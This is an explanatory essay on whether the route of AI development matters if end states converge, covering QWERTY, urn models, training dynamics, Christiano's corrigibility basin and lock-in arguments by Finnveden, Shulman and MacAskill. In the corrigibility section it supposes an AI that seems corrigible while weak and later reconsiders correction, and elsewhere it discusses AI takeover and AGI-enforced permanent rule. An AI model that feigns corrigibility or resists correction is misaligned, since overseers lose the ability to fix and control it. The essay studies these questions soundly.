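# Path dependence in AI development: how much the route matters if the end state is the same

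## What does it mean to say that the route matters?

A process is path dependent when its end state depends on its earlier history. The idea took its present form in the 1980s, when economists used it to explain how an industry could settle on one technical standard even though another would have worked as well or better. Historians and political scientists then applied it to laws, institutions and the growth of cities. In artificial intelligence (AI), the question of path dependence comes up both for a whole society, which builds and absorbs AI systems over decades, and for a single model, which a developer trains over weeks or months. In both cases, a route is the sequence of systems, decisions and events that leads to an end state, and an end state is the condition in which development settles. A process converges when different routes lead to the same end state, which is the opposite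 of path dependence.

### Two claims in one phrase

People who say that the route matters may mean either of two things, and the two are easy to run together.

People who say the route matters may mean that some routes to the same end state do more damage than others. Imagine two countries that both end up with AI systems on which hospitals and power companies can safely rely. In one country, developers found the dangerous faults in testing, while in the other, the faults went unnoticed until they harmed patients and customers, some of whom died. Nobody inspecting the finished systems could tell the countries apart, but the deaths in the second country can't be undone. Harm done between the start of development and the end state is transitional harm.

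Or they may mean that the route determines the end state, which is the only one of these meanings that counts as path dependence. In that case, the second country never gets to the safe systems because its early choices led somewhere else.

Let E(r) be the end state of a route r, and H(r) all the harm done along it before development settles. The claim about transitional harm is that E(r) = E(s) for two routes r and s, but H(r) and H(s) differ, perhaps enormously. Path dependence is the claim that E(r) and E(s) differ. Neither claim implies the other. For example, two routes could end in different places but do equal harm on the way.

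The claims also need different evidence. A difference partway along the route doesn't prove anything about the end state. The political scientist Page (2006) illustrates this in *Path Dependence* with the westward expansion of the United States. Whether farmers, trappers or gold rushers went first affected which region filled up first, but people would probably have moved from Ohio to California even without the gold strike near Sutter's Mill. Equally, the fact that the country was eventually settled doesn't show that the choice of route was harmless to the people living along it.

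The claims do overlap in the extreme case of a catastrophe bad enough to stop development permanently, which would be both a harm along the way and a different end state.

### A keyboard and a theory

The standard example of path dependence is the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) tried to explain why typists were still using a layout that Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, had developed by trial and error between 1867 and 1873 to stop his machine's typebars from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over production, and for years the business nearly failed. At the start of the 1880s there can't have been many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the country. Rival designs had no typebars to jam, so their makers could choose a more sensible layout. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was moving to QWERTY, just as the engineering reason for it was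 disappearing.

David's explanation starts with touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which its teachers adapted to Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Offices now benefited from owning machines whose layout typists knew, and typists benefited from learning the layout that most offices used. Each new QWERTY typist therefore made QWERTY a little cheaper to use relative to its rivals. Retraining was costly for typists, while manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, so manufacturers switched to QWERTY. David thought this process had fixed the industry on "the wrong system". As evidence, he cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

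Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) describes the mechanism in general form. People choose one after another between technologies, and each technology improves as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. A few chance decisions early on can give one technology a lead, which improves it and attracts more adopters. In Arthur's model, the economy can end up locked in to a technology that is not the most efficient one. Nobody could have predicted the winner from supply and demand, and ordinary taxes or subsidies don't easily dislodge it. Writers on the long-run future have since borrowed the term "lock-in", and Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) applies it to the values and institutions of a whole civilisation.

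### Two urns

An urn of coloured balls can illustrate both claims. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. We draw a ball at random, put it back, add another ball of the same colour, and repeat this indefinitely. What share of the balls will be red in the long run?

Take three draws that come out red, red, blue. Their probability is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. For red, blue, red it is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is again 1/12. The order makes no difference, and in general any particular sequence of n draws with k reds has probability

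k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

There are n! / (k! (n − k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two expressions cancels nearly everything and leaves 1/(n + 1) as the chance of getting exactly k reds, whatever k is. After a hundred draws, fifty reds are as likely as three or ninety-seven. As the draws go on, the share of red settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The share of red settles because each new ball is a smaller fraction of the total, so the early draws have most of the influence on where it ends up. The first draw moves the share from one half to either two thirds or one third, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point.

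Suppose we change one rule and add a ball of the *opposite* colour after each draw. If red gets ahead, red draws become more likely, and every red draw adds a blue ball. When the urn holds N balls and red leads by D, the next ball added is red with probability equal to the current share of blue, so the expected change in the lead is −D/N. Any lead therefore shrinks on average, and the share of red tends to one half whatever the early draws were.

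Suppose the first eight draws from each urn are all red. In the same-colour urn, which is path-dependent, this happens one time in nine and leaves nine red balls and one blue. The long-run share of red from there averages 90 per cent. In the opposite-colour urn, which converges, it happens once in 362,880 times and leaves one red ball and nine blue. By the time that urn holds a thousand balls, the share of red will typically be within about a percentage point of one half.

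The convergent case can include transitional harm without any change to the rules. Suppose someone pays a fine after every draw that leaves the urn more than 60 per cent red. If the first draw is blue, the urn then holds two reds and one blue, and the fine is due immediately. If the first draw is red, there may never be a fine. Both runs end at one half, so someone who looked only at the end would wrongly conclude that the first draw made no difference.

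The same-colour urn shows a milder form of path dependence than the keyboard story, because it can settle at a 63–37 split. David relied on a stronger version, in which returns increase without bound. In that version, one colour's share tends to 100 per cent with probability one, but which colour it will be is not settled at the start.

### Kinds of dependence on the past

By 2006 the phrase "path dependence" had spread so widely that, in Page's view, it meant little more than "history matters". He therefore distinguished outcome dependence, where the next outcome depends on the past, from equilibrium dependence, where the long-run pattern of outcomes depends on the past. Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but not the other way round. In the opposite-colour urn, every draw depends on earlier draws, but the long-run share doesn't. The question about AI concerns equilibrium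 dependence, and "path dependence" without qualification is best read in that sense.

Page also sorts processes by what it is about the past that counts.

| Kind of dependence | What the next outcome depends on | One of Page's examples |
|---|---|---|
| State | Which of a fixed, finite number of conditions the process is in | Two parties that take turns at the top of the ballot |
| "Phat" (an anagram of "path") | Which outcomes have occurred, in any order | A juror who counts the earlier votes to convict |
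| Path | Which outcomes have occurred, and in what order | A juror who also weighs who voted when |
| Early path | Only what happened before some cut-off | An urn that loses one colour once the other comes up three times running |
| Recent path | Only the last few outcomes | An urn from which each added ball is later removed |

In these terms, the same-colour urn is phat-dependent and not path-dependent, because only the totals matter. The distinction also applies to training. If two models see the same examples in a different order and turn out differently, the order mattered. If they differ only when the mixture of examples differs, a developer can ignore the order and focus on the mixture.

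The ergodic theorem, which Page thinks historians neglect, is the hardest test for any claim that history matters in the long run. If a process has a finite number of states, the rules for moving between them never change, and some sequence of moves, however unlikely, leads from any state to any other, then the long-run distribution of outcomes is the same whatever the process's history. To establish path dependence, one has to show that one of these conditions fails, because the rules change, the number of states is unlimited, or there is a state with no way back. Page warns that the last of these is harder to show than it sounds. He adds that with enough states, the process may take so long to reach the long-run distribution that the distribution is useless as a prediction.

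Positive feedback alone doesn't prove that the route matters. Early in the last century, petrol, steam and electric cars all became cheaper and more convenient as more people used them, and electric cars at first outsold petrol ones. But the feedback was much stronger for petrol, because drivers could carry it in a can and most Americans lived outside the cities. Page guesses that petrol would win in nearly every rerun of that history. An AI industry in which success breeds success could likewise reach the same end state from any starting point.

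Page attributes path dependence to exclusion, in which choosing one option makes another less attractive. He imagines a door-to-door salesman who offers one of two keyboards at each visit. If buying one keyboard makes it more attractive to the neighbours without changing the appeal of the other, everybody eventually owns both, whichever sold first. The order of sales starts to matter once each purchase makes the rival keyboard less worth having, as happens when money, time, space or attention is short.

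### How often is a bad outcome both lasting and avoidable?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accepted that the past constrains the present, but disputed the inference that markets therefore get stuck with bad choices. Their 1995 paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, splits path dependence into three degrees. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects, but nothing is lost by it. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this at the time. In the third, the outcome is bad, and somebody knew, then or later, of a feasible way to a better one. They consider the first two degrees common and the third very hard to demonstrate.

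In an example of Arthur's, technology A gives its first adopter a payoff of 10 and technology B gives its first adopter 4, but B's payoff grows faster. If all adopters eventually get the same payoff, B is the better choice once there are more than thirty of them. The first adopter picks A, the others follow, and everybody ends up worse off than they might have been. Liebowitz and Margolis ask why nobody steps in. Suppose A and B are two towns competing for firms, each with a single landowner. If a hundred firms are expected, the landowner in A can profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting them, and the landowner in B can outbid that by spending up to 2,090. For the bad outcome to last, somebody must know that B is better and fail to profit from knowing it.

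They also found the favourite cases weak. Betamax, supposedly the better video format, lost to VHS, but the two machines were technically close and differed mainly in cassette size. Sony had chosen a cassette small enough to carry, which at first held one hour. The larger VHS cassette held two hours, and in 1977 RCA was selling a four-hour VHS machine for $1,000. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States because buyers wanted longer recordings.

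Critics have also challenged David's keyboard example. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) disputed the history behind it. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) concludes that the layout was close to the best available solution to the problem its designers faced in 1873, although that problem soon disappeared. In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tried to reproduce the effect in the laboratory by testing whether market participants would stay with an inferior product. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that they found no case of it and concluded that the danger existed mostly in theorists' minds.

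In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David replies that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. It is a property of how a process unfolds, and whether the result is inefficient is a separate question. This seems right as a definition, and it doesn't affect the example of the two urns. It is also a retreat from the "wrong system" of 1985, though David said even then that his story could not establish how much of the world works this way. Klein (2007), in *Paul David on Path Dependence*, called a later answer to the critics "surprisingly weak and tentative".

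The critics seem to have the stronger argument about keyboards and video recorders. It is less clear how far that argument applies to AI, because their remedy needs someone who owns the better option and profits from it. A company that avoids injuring strangers receives little of the benefit. Training is even less like a market. The landowner could look ahead and pay for a better start, but nothing in the training procedure plays that role. Only the developer can, by changing the procedure.

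### How a neural network is trained

A neural network is a very large formula. It turns an input into numbers, multiplies and combines them in many layers, and produces an output. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. In a language model, the input is text, and the output is a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. The weights start random, and training changes them.

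Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss on a word is about 0.7 if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and about 4.6 if the probability was 1/100.

The weights then change by gradient descent. For each weight w, the computer works out how fast the loss L would rise if that weight went up slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

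new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. The computer updates all the weights at once using a small batch of examples, then repeats this with another batch, often hundreds of thousands of times. The procedure uses only the slope at the weights' current values, with no plan for where they should end up.

In this account, chance determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Software draws both from a random-number generator, and a single number, the seed, fixes what the generator produces. Changing only the seed is the simplest way to send a model down a different route.

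A toy model shows how the starting weights can affect the final ones. Suppose a program scores photographs for the presence of a cow by the formula *a* × (cow shape) + *b* × (grass), where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The correct score is 1 for a cow and 0 otherwise, and the loss is the squared error. In the training photographs, grass appears whenever a cow does and never otherwise, so any weights with *a* + *b* = 1 give a loss of zero. Because the two features always occur together, gradient descent changes *a* and *b* by the same amount at every step, and the difference between them stays constant. Training that starts from *a* = 0 and *b* = 0 therefore ends at 0.5 and 0.5, while training that starts from 0.8 and 0 ends at 0.9 and 0.1.

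The two finished models are indistinguishable on the training photographs, but one scores a photograph of a cow on a beach 0.5 and the other scores it 0.9. A model's behaviour on inputs unlike those it was trained on is called its off-distribution behaviour, and in this example it depends entirely on where training started. Two routes can therefore reach equal loss without reaching the same end state. Different weights don't prove that the end states differ, because two networks with different weights can compute the same function.

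Developers train large language models in stages. During pretraining, a long first stage, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet much use as an assistant. The later stages, called post-training, shape the model's behavior and sharpen particular skills. In part of post-training, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers, using much the same kind of loss as in pretraining.

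Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer or a program, or carries out a task with software tools. A person or another program scores the result, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A model never receives a score for an approach it never tries, so an early habit can narrow the range of behaviour that later training can reinforce. This resembles the same-colour urn, although a developer can counter it by rewarding variety or supplying examples of the missing approach.

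Developers also stop training because the budget or schedule requires it, rather than because the weights have stopped changing. A model's end state is therefore its state when training stopped. Two runs that would have produced the same model after another year of training are different models if both are released today. Researchers say a training process has high path dependence when small changes to it lead to large changes in how the finished model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, and low path dependence when the finished models are similar.

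## Do different routes of AI development end in the same place?

Nobody can rerun a society from a different starting point, as researchers can retrain a model from a different seed, so people who disagree about whether societies converge have to rely on argument and a little history. The opposite-colour urn converges because its rule pushes the share of red back towards one half whenever it moves away. If every route through AI development leads to the same place, something must similarly push the routes together. Writers have suggested three candidates: the laws of nature, which put the same inventions within everyone's reach; moral reasoning, which might lead careful thinkers to the same values; and AI systems that help people to correct the systems themselves.

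### Does every invention arrive in the end?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) conjectured in *The Future of Humanity* that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops. He called this the "technological completion conjecture", and his definition of technology includes techniques and institutions as well as machines.

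The conjecture allows for very different histories. Funding one line of research over another makes some capabilities arrive sooner, and Bostrom accepts that in a rerun of history the Industrial Revolution might have started elsewhere or never happened. But a neglected capability gets easier to reach as instruments and general understanding improve, until a tiny effort is enough. If nobody had funded large language models in the 2010s and 2020s, computers would still have become cheaper, and on this view some small group would eventually have trained one.

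He names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of work would produce it. Or people might continue doing science indefinitely and still never build a technology they could have built. The condition that work continues could also fail, since a catastrophe or a permanent ban might end the work.

A more serious limit is that the conjecture covers only what people are able to do. As Bostrom points out, having a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. The results may depend on the order of inventions, laws and cultures, and luck. For example, police in one society could use a technology to find lost children, while police in another use the same technology to find dissidents.

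The conjecture may even support the opposite view, that different routes end in different places. If it is possible to keep a government in power indefinitely, people will eventually have the means to do so. And once a society has invented everything, no new invention can destabilize whoever is in charge.

### Would careful thinkers end up with the same values?

A lot of moral disagreement is disagreement about facts. Two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia may want the same things but expect the law to have different consequences. Other disagreements come from reasoning errors that people would admit if someone pointed them out. Better information and patient AI advisers should reduce both kinds. If little else divides people, societies with very different histories could end up wanting much the same future.

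William MacAskill (2025), in an essay in *Better Futures* written with Fin Moorhouse, sets out this argument and then rejects it. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that AI could give everybody far more capacity to reflect, and imagine each person running billions of simulations of themselves, each thinking for millions of years. They also grant that opinion in much of the world has moved in the same direction on slavery, democracy and the position of women. But they doubt, for several reasons, that this will continue.

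People now agree mainly about goods that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of desires will both want to cure malaria. With much more powerful technology, the first might design a life of uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would think close to worthless.

People may also come to share moral views because dissent would harm them. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Such agreement may not last once the pressure ends. Past moral progress also depended on mistreated groups campaigning for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and the designers of a digital mind could prevent it from doing so by making it enjoy its servitude.

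MacAskill and Moorhouse add a comparison with walking. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may not be. If each person's views wander at random, then after a time *t* the typical distances are

from the starting point: proportional to √t

between two people: proportional to √(2t)

The second is larger because the two people wander independently, so the variances of their positions add. A hundred times as much reflection would leave them about ten times as far apart.

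This result is built into the model, though, because nothing pulls the walkers towards any view. Even a weak pull towards one view, if it strengthens with distance, eventually stops the gap between the walkers from growing. The dispute is therefore about whether careful thought exerts such a pull.

Different routes might end in the same place if moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would make convergence more likely, but they expect that the correct morality would strike most people as very strange and that people wouldn't necessarily act on it. If believing that something is wrong automatically motivates people to avoid it, they may prefer not to find out, and if it doesn't, they may find out and carry on. Without moral facts, people reflect from different starting points and by different methods,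 with no shared correct answer to converge on. Even two convinced utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are the most pleasant and what kind of brain or computer produces them with the fewest resources.

It is even easier for an AI system to know what is right without caring about it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he set out in separate work, holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. A chess program doesn't start playing for draws as it gets better at chess. A highly capable system could understand human morality in detail and use that understanding only to predict what people will do. The thesis is about what is possible, so it can't be used to predict which goals a real training process will produce, but it does imply that a sufficiently intelligent system need not turn out good.

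The historical evidence is inconclusive. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Jackson and Medvedev, which they warn they haven't checked, finding that Western countries and the rest of the world have moved further apart over the past forty years on questions such as divorce and homosexuality. They also list three possible explanations for the convergence that seems to have happened. The first is that liberal values spread in a single wave, and different values could easily have spread instead. If so, values today might be less individualistic had the industrial revolution happened in China. The second is that post-industrial economies favour liberal views, and the third is that global trade and the risk of war reward conformity. They argue that, under all three explanations, past progress doesn't lead to further progress after AI has transformed the economy.

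Their case is strongest against a demanding kind of convergence, in which nearly everyone reaches the correct view and acts on it precisely enough to secure at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. Two societies might both fall short of that and still have abolished torture and hunger. Someone who would happily accept either society has much less reason to care which one the route leads to.

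### An AI that helps people correct it

*Corrigibility* (2017), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, gives a reason to expect different AI systems to end up behaving acceptably. He calls an AI corrigible if it helps its overseers to find and fix its faults, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. A sufficiently corrigible system, he claims, tends to become more corrigible over time. If so, developers only need to start the system within a "broad basin of attraction", a range of starting points that lead to acceptable behaviour, rather than get its values exactly right.

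Christiano's argument begins with an AI that does what its overseer would currently approve of. The overseer wants the off switch to work and doesn't want to be lied to. He thinks these preferences are easy to predict, even for a system with a poor grasp of human values in general.

The AI then helps to design its successor. A system with a slightly wrong goal of its own would normally build a successor with the same goal, because that is the best way to achieve it. A corrigible system that has slightly misunderstood its overseer still tries to build a successor that understands the overseer better, because it knows the overseer would want that.

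Some invented numbers show why this matters. Let x be the error in one generation of systems. Suppose each generation removes half of the error it inherits and adds one unit of its own:

new x = x/2 + 1

An error that starts at 10 falls to 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on towards 2. An error that starts at 0 rises to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, also towards 2. If each generation instead kept all of the inherited error and added one unit, an error that started at 10 would reach 30 after twenty generations.

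The halving lasts only while the AI still wants correction and someone can notice what needs correcting. Christiano acknowledges that the first condition may not hold. He mostly sets aside inputs unlike the training data, where the AI's predictions about its overseer might fail, and he accepts that some small changes would push a system out of the basin. He also warns against relying on an AI that accepts correction only because it happens to share its overseer's long-term values, since a slight difference in those values would make them adversaries.

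Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, also worried that an AI might seem corrigible while it was less capable than people, then behave in unforeseen ways when it became more intelligent and reconsidered the principle of corrigibility. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a principle it looks up and reconsiders. He described his account as informal and thought there was about an even chance that a clean concept of corrigibility exists, one that people could state in advance and that would matter for analysing AI systems.

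*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a formal method for turning a goal into a corrigible version of itself. When the AI accepts an update, it receives the reward it predicts it would have got if it could block the update without penalty, so it gains nothing by resisting. An extension covers any new agents that the AI creates. In two gridworlds (very simple simulated environments made of squares), agents learned these goals and behaved as intended. This suggests that developers can build in corrigibility in small cases, but the experiments didn't test whether a roughly corrigible system becomes more corrigible by itself.

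Even if Christiano is right, societies may not end up in the same place, because a corrigible AI moves towards what its overseer wants, and a parliament and a dictator want different things. The route may also affect whether a developer's AI enters the basin of corrigibility at all.

### Do present systems shape the next ones?

Katja Grace (2024) argued for path dependence in a short note for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. She thinks slowing AI down is worthwhile to avoid extinction, but that even without that risk, it might be worth developing AI very carefully rather than as fast as possible. The systems people build now will shape the ones that follow, and different long-term paths lead to different places. If the first roughly human-level AI were a simulated human brain, she would expect events to unfold quite differently than if it resembled GPT, OpenAI's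 family of language models. In her view, people who want to go as fast as possible are asking for whichever future can be reached first.

She pictures humanity on a plateau from which it could climb very different hills. Someone who always takes the steepest way up will reach the top of a nearby hill, even if there is a higher one farther away. Gradient descent has the same weakness in the other direction, since it follows the steepest way down and can settle in a nearby valley even if there is a deeper one elsewhere.

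The note is only a few paragraphs long and doesn't explain how one generation of systems constrains the next. When it appeared on the forum LessWrong as *The first future and the best future*, one reader asked how going slower would produce more care, and how care would produce a better outcome. That reader had studied the history of technology and found no convincing sign of a trade-off between speed and good results. Another reader thought that delay would require so much coordination, and the loss of so many freedoms, that it might raise the risk of permanent totalitarian rule.

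A third reader did supply a mechanism. Heavy investment in language models takes money from other approaches, and a cohort of researchers is trained in little else, so there may later be nobody left to teach the alternatives. This is exclusion in Page's sense. Williams (2025), in *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution*, makes the much stronger claim that the order in which types of AI arrive irreversibly determines the outcome, but proposes ways to test this and reports no results.

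Bostrom's conjecture suggests that losing a generation of specialists in a neglected approach would only delay its development. If neglected approaches get easier with time, somebody will eventually return to them. The route can matter permanently only if something closes off the alternatives before then.

### What is lock-in?

Such an event is usually called lock-in. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that a feature of the long-run future locks in at a particular time if how it would turn out was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. They are most concerned with values. Global value lock-in happens when powerful actors might have adopted many different values before a certain time, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt values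 outside it.

Other definitions are stricter. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* requires that key aspects of the future be almost impossible to change, but it can be unclear who would find it impossible, since a dictator could hold elections tomorrow but never will. One of the definitions collected in *What is lock-in* requires that some property of the world will very probably hold for a very long time. That excludes a case William MacAskill thinks is important, in which either the United States or China comes to dominate the world and then changes its form of government many times. Which country won may still matter forever, even though no particular government lasts.

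Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of their wording, which doesn't distinguish a rash decision to fix today's opinions from the settled views of a society that has thought for centuries and is now unlikely to change its mind. There is also no sharp line for how much uncertainty has to fall before something counts as locked in. In the same-colour urn, for example, every draw locks in the long-run share a little.

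They offer a simple reason to expect some lock-in eventually. If a society has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of entering a condition it will never leave, the chance that it has not done so after 5,000 years is 0.999 to the power 5,000, or less than one per cent. The ergodic theorem would not apply to such a society, because it rules out lasting effects of history only if there is some way back from every state. The argument doesn't establish where the society settles, and if several permanent conditions are possible, the route may determine which one it enters.

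### How could values or rulers last for ever?

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, August 2025) makes the most detailed case that such permanent conditions are coming within reach. He looks for effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a substantial fraction of civilisation's lifetime, as the effects of extinction would, and that predictably change the expected value of the future. Path dependence itself requires only the first two properties, but the third matters to anyone who wants to steer the future.

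MacAskill assumes that developers will probably build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within the lifetime of people now alive. Finnveden and colleagues define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. MacAskill also expects AGI to speed up technological progress enormously. He argues that values have kept changing until now because leaders died, couldn't choose their successors' values and couldn't build institutions that reliably did what they wanted. New technology, mistakes, rebels and foreign rivals also upset their plans. AI could weaken all these limits.

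It could do so most directly through institutions. A dominant government could write a constitution, train an AGI to understand and enforce it, and put the AGI in charge of robot police and soldiers. The government would store copies of the AGI's weights in many places. If anyone suspected that later versions had drifted, it could reload the original and ask for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

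Storing the weights is the easy part. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting a given digit, the chance that a majority vote gets the digit wrong is about 3 × (1/1,000)², or three in a million. More copies reduce that chance further.

Keeping the AGI's values fixed while it learns is harder. Human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions that experience can change, and Finnveden and colleagues say the same might be true of AGI. They suggest frequently resetting systems to a tested state and having copies with different experiences check one another. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift, but they can't rule out every source of it. The plan also requires a way to give an AGI the intended goals, which they say nobody has yet.

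Immortality would remove another limit. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind or trained a close imitation of it, he might have filled the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. The evidence on how much death limits dictatorships is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Most dictators evidently fall for other reasons, so immortality would matter mainly to a ruler who had also dealt with coups and wars.

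A government that can design its citizens wouldn't need to police them, because it could create people who sincerely support it. MacAskill thinks moral progress could also stop without a dictator. Science may advance as younger scientists replace older ones who rarely change their minds, and moral progress may work the same way. If so, it would stop if parents and companies chose the next generation's opinions. People might also edit their own convictions. A religious zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt, and members of a political movement might press one another to prove their loyalty by making it permanent.

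The remaining mechanisms concern rivals. A single world power faces no competitors who might force it to change, and MacAskill expects rapid AI progress to turn a small lead into a decisive one. If no single power wins, permanent borders could have a similar effect. He suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever receives them first can keep them indefinitely. He calculates that sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way, and to galaxies beyond it, would take only the energy the Sun emits in minutes or hours. Allocating star systems would favour whoever was strongest at that moment under a first-come rule, or whoever was richest under an auction. But he acknowledges that defenders have never kept their advantage for long on Earth, where new weapons eventually overcame both castles and trenches.

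### From ten years to for ever

Lock-in does not require all of these technologies at the outset. MacAskill describes a world government that will very probably survive for ten years. It uses those years to make its survival very likely for another twenty, then uses those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden and colleagues make a similar point, and add that the rulers could decide gradually what they want to preserve. Lock-in might therefore have no specific date.

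Suppose each of these terms carries a 10 per cent risk of losing power. After n terms, the government has survived with probability

0.9 to the power n, for a total of 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years

The government has a 35 per cent chance of lasting through ten terms, or about 10,000 years, and still has a 12 per cent chance of lasting through twenty, or more than ten million years. If the risk also halves with each term, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the chance that the government never falls is about 81 per cent.

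MacAskill's argument assumes that a ruler who secures power for one period can use it to secure a longer one, which is doubtful. Rulers have always tried to entrench themselves, and MacAskill takes the long record of purges as a sign that they will try again. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But MacAskill also cites Mary I, who burned English Protestants, and Elizabeth I, who was executing Catholics a few years later. Rulers have tried to control the future much more often than they have succeeded. His argument therefore depends on AI removing the causes of failure, which the historical record can't confirm.

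MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how uncertain the outcome still is. The first draw from the same-colour urn happens to reduce variance by a third too. Before that draw, the long-run share of red is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, which gives a variance of 1/12. After one ball of either colour is drawn, the variance is 1/18.

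On this estimate, the rest of the century matters about as much as the first ball drawn. One draw with that much influence matters a great deal, but it still leaves two thirds of the variance. The title of MacAskill's summary for Forethought's newsletter, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, makes the influence sound greater than that.

The figure is also a personal judgement and depends on his expectations about AI. In that summary he gave a chance of over one in three that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, would begin within ten years. Someone who expects slower progress should choose a lower figure. Variance is sensitive to extremes, so the estimate depends heavily on how much better the best futures are than ordinary ones.

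### Do the effects wash out?

Many people who care about the far future doubt that anyone can improve it except by preventing extinction. They say the effects of other choices fade over thousands or millions of years. If they are right, routes on which humanity survives tend to end in the same place.

MacAskill replies that a turbulent past doesn't prove the future will be turbulent too. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then stays in one slot. He also argues that extinction is less of a special case than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos at around 50 per cent. If both chances are one half, there is only a 25 per cent chance that the region stays empty.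 Preventing extinction would then mostly affect which civilisation lives here, so anyone who thinks it worthwhile is already comparing one civilisation with another.

An AI takeover raises the same issue, because the AI systems would probably build their own civilisation. Anyone who calls the takeover a long-run disaster must judge that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow that judgement but forbid a similar one about American or Chinese dominance.

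This works against an opponent who makes an exception for extinction. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes no such exception in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*. He holds that nobody can justifiably believe that any action available now will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now. He argues that an action has some chance of producing infinitely many good and bad effects, which would swamp any finite ones in the calculation. He also argues that people have no idea which actions make good results more likely over such a period. He thinks nobody can justifiably say that the distant consequences of even nuclear war or human extinction would more probably be bad than good.

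Schwitzgebel's objection counts against MacAskill's requirement of predictable value, but not against the other two conditions. It doesn't show that routes converge, because an early event could decide the whole future in a way that nobody could predict. History would then be thoroughly path-dependent and impossible to steer. The objection does expose a gap, since several of the mechanisms would make values last without making it clear whether the result is good. An immortal ruler might be a permanent tyrant, or might live long enough to learn from mistakes. MacAskill's best case for a predictable effect concerns dictatorship, because he thinks people who seize absolute power are unusually likely to be sadists or psychopaths.

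Other critics doubt that anything would last so long. A reader of the Forethought newsletter asked what happens when several immortal institutions with conflicting values compete. Natural selection might continue among them, leaving the future no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. MacAskill would have to answer that a single power would rule the world or that defences would stay strong permanently, and neither is certain. Holden Karnofsky, who argued on his blog Cold Takes that this could be the most important century in history, wrote a post on lock-in called *Weak point in "most important century"*. He described his main discussion of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy".

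Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that very stable institutions would be feasible, and they don't claim that the future depends heavily on events from here. It might not, if almost nobody would build an institution whose goals they couldn't later change, or if most people would come to similar conclusions after thinking for long enough. If every society that took philosophy seriously ended up in the same place, early choices could be permanent only in societies that didn't take it seriously.

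The case for convergence is fairly good for technology but weak for values and power. The case for permanent path dependence holds if somebody gains enough power, has AI that reliably keeps to its goals, and wants to prevent further change. None of these conditions has been met yet, and no experiment can show how likely they are.

The route could matter permanently even if all routes lead to identical institutions run by identical machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention moral views on which good and bad things don't cancel out, so no amount of later happiness makes up for an atrocity. On such a view, every preventable atrocity along the way lowers the value of the best future still available.

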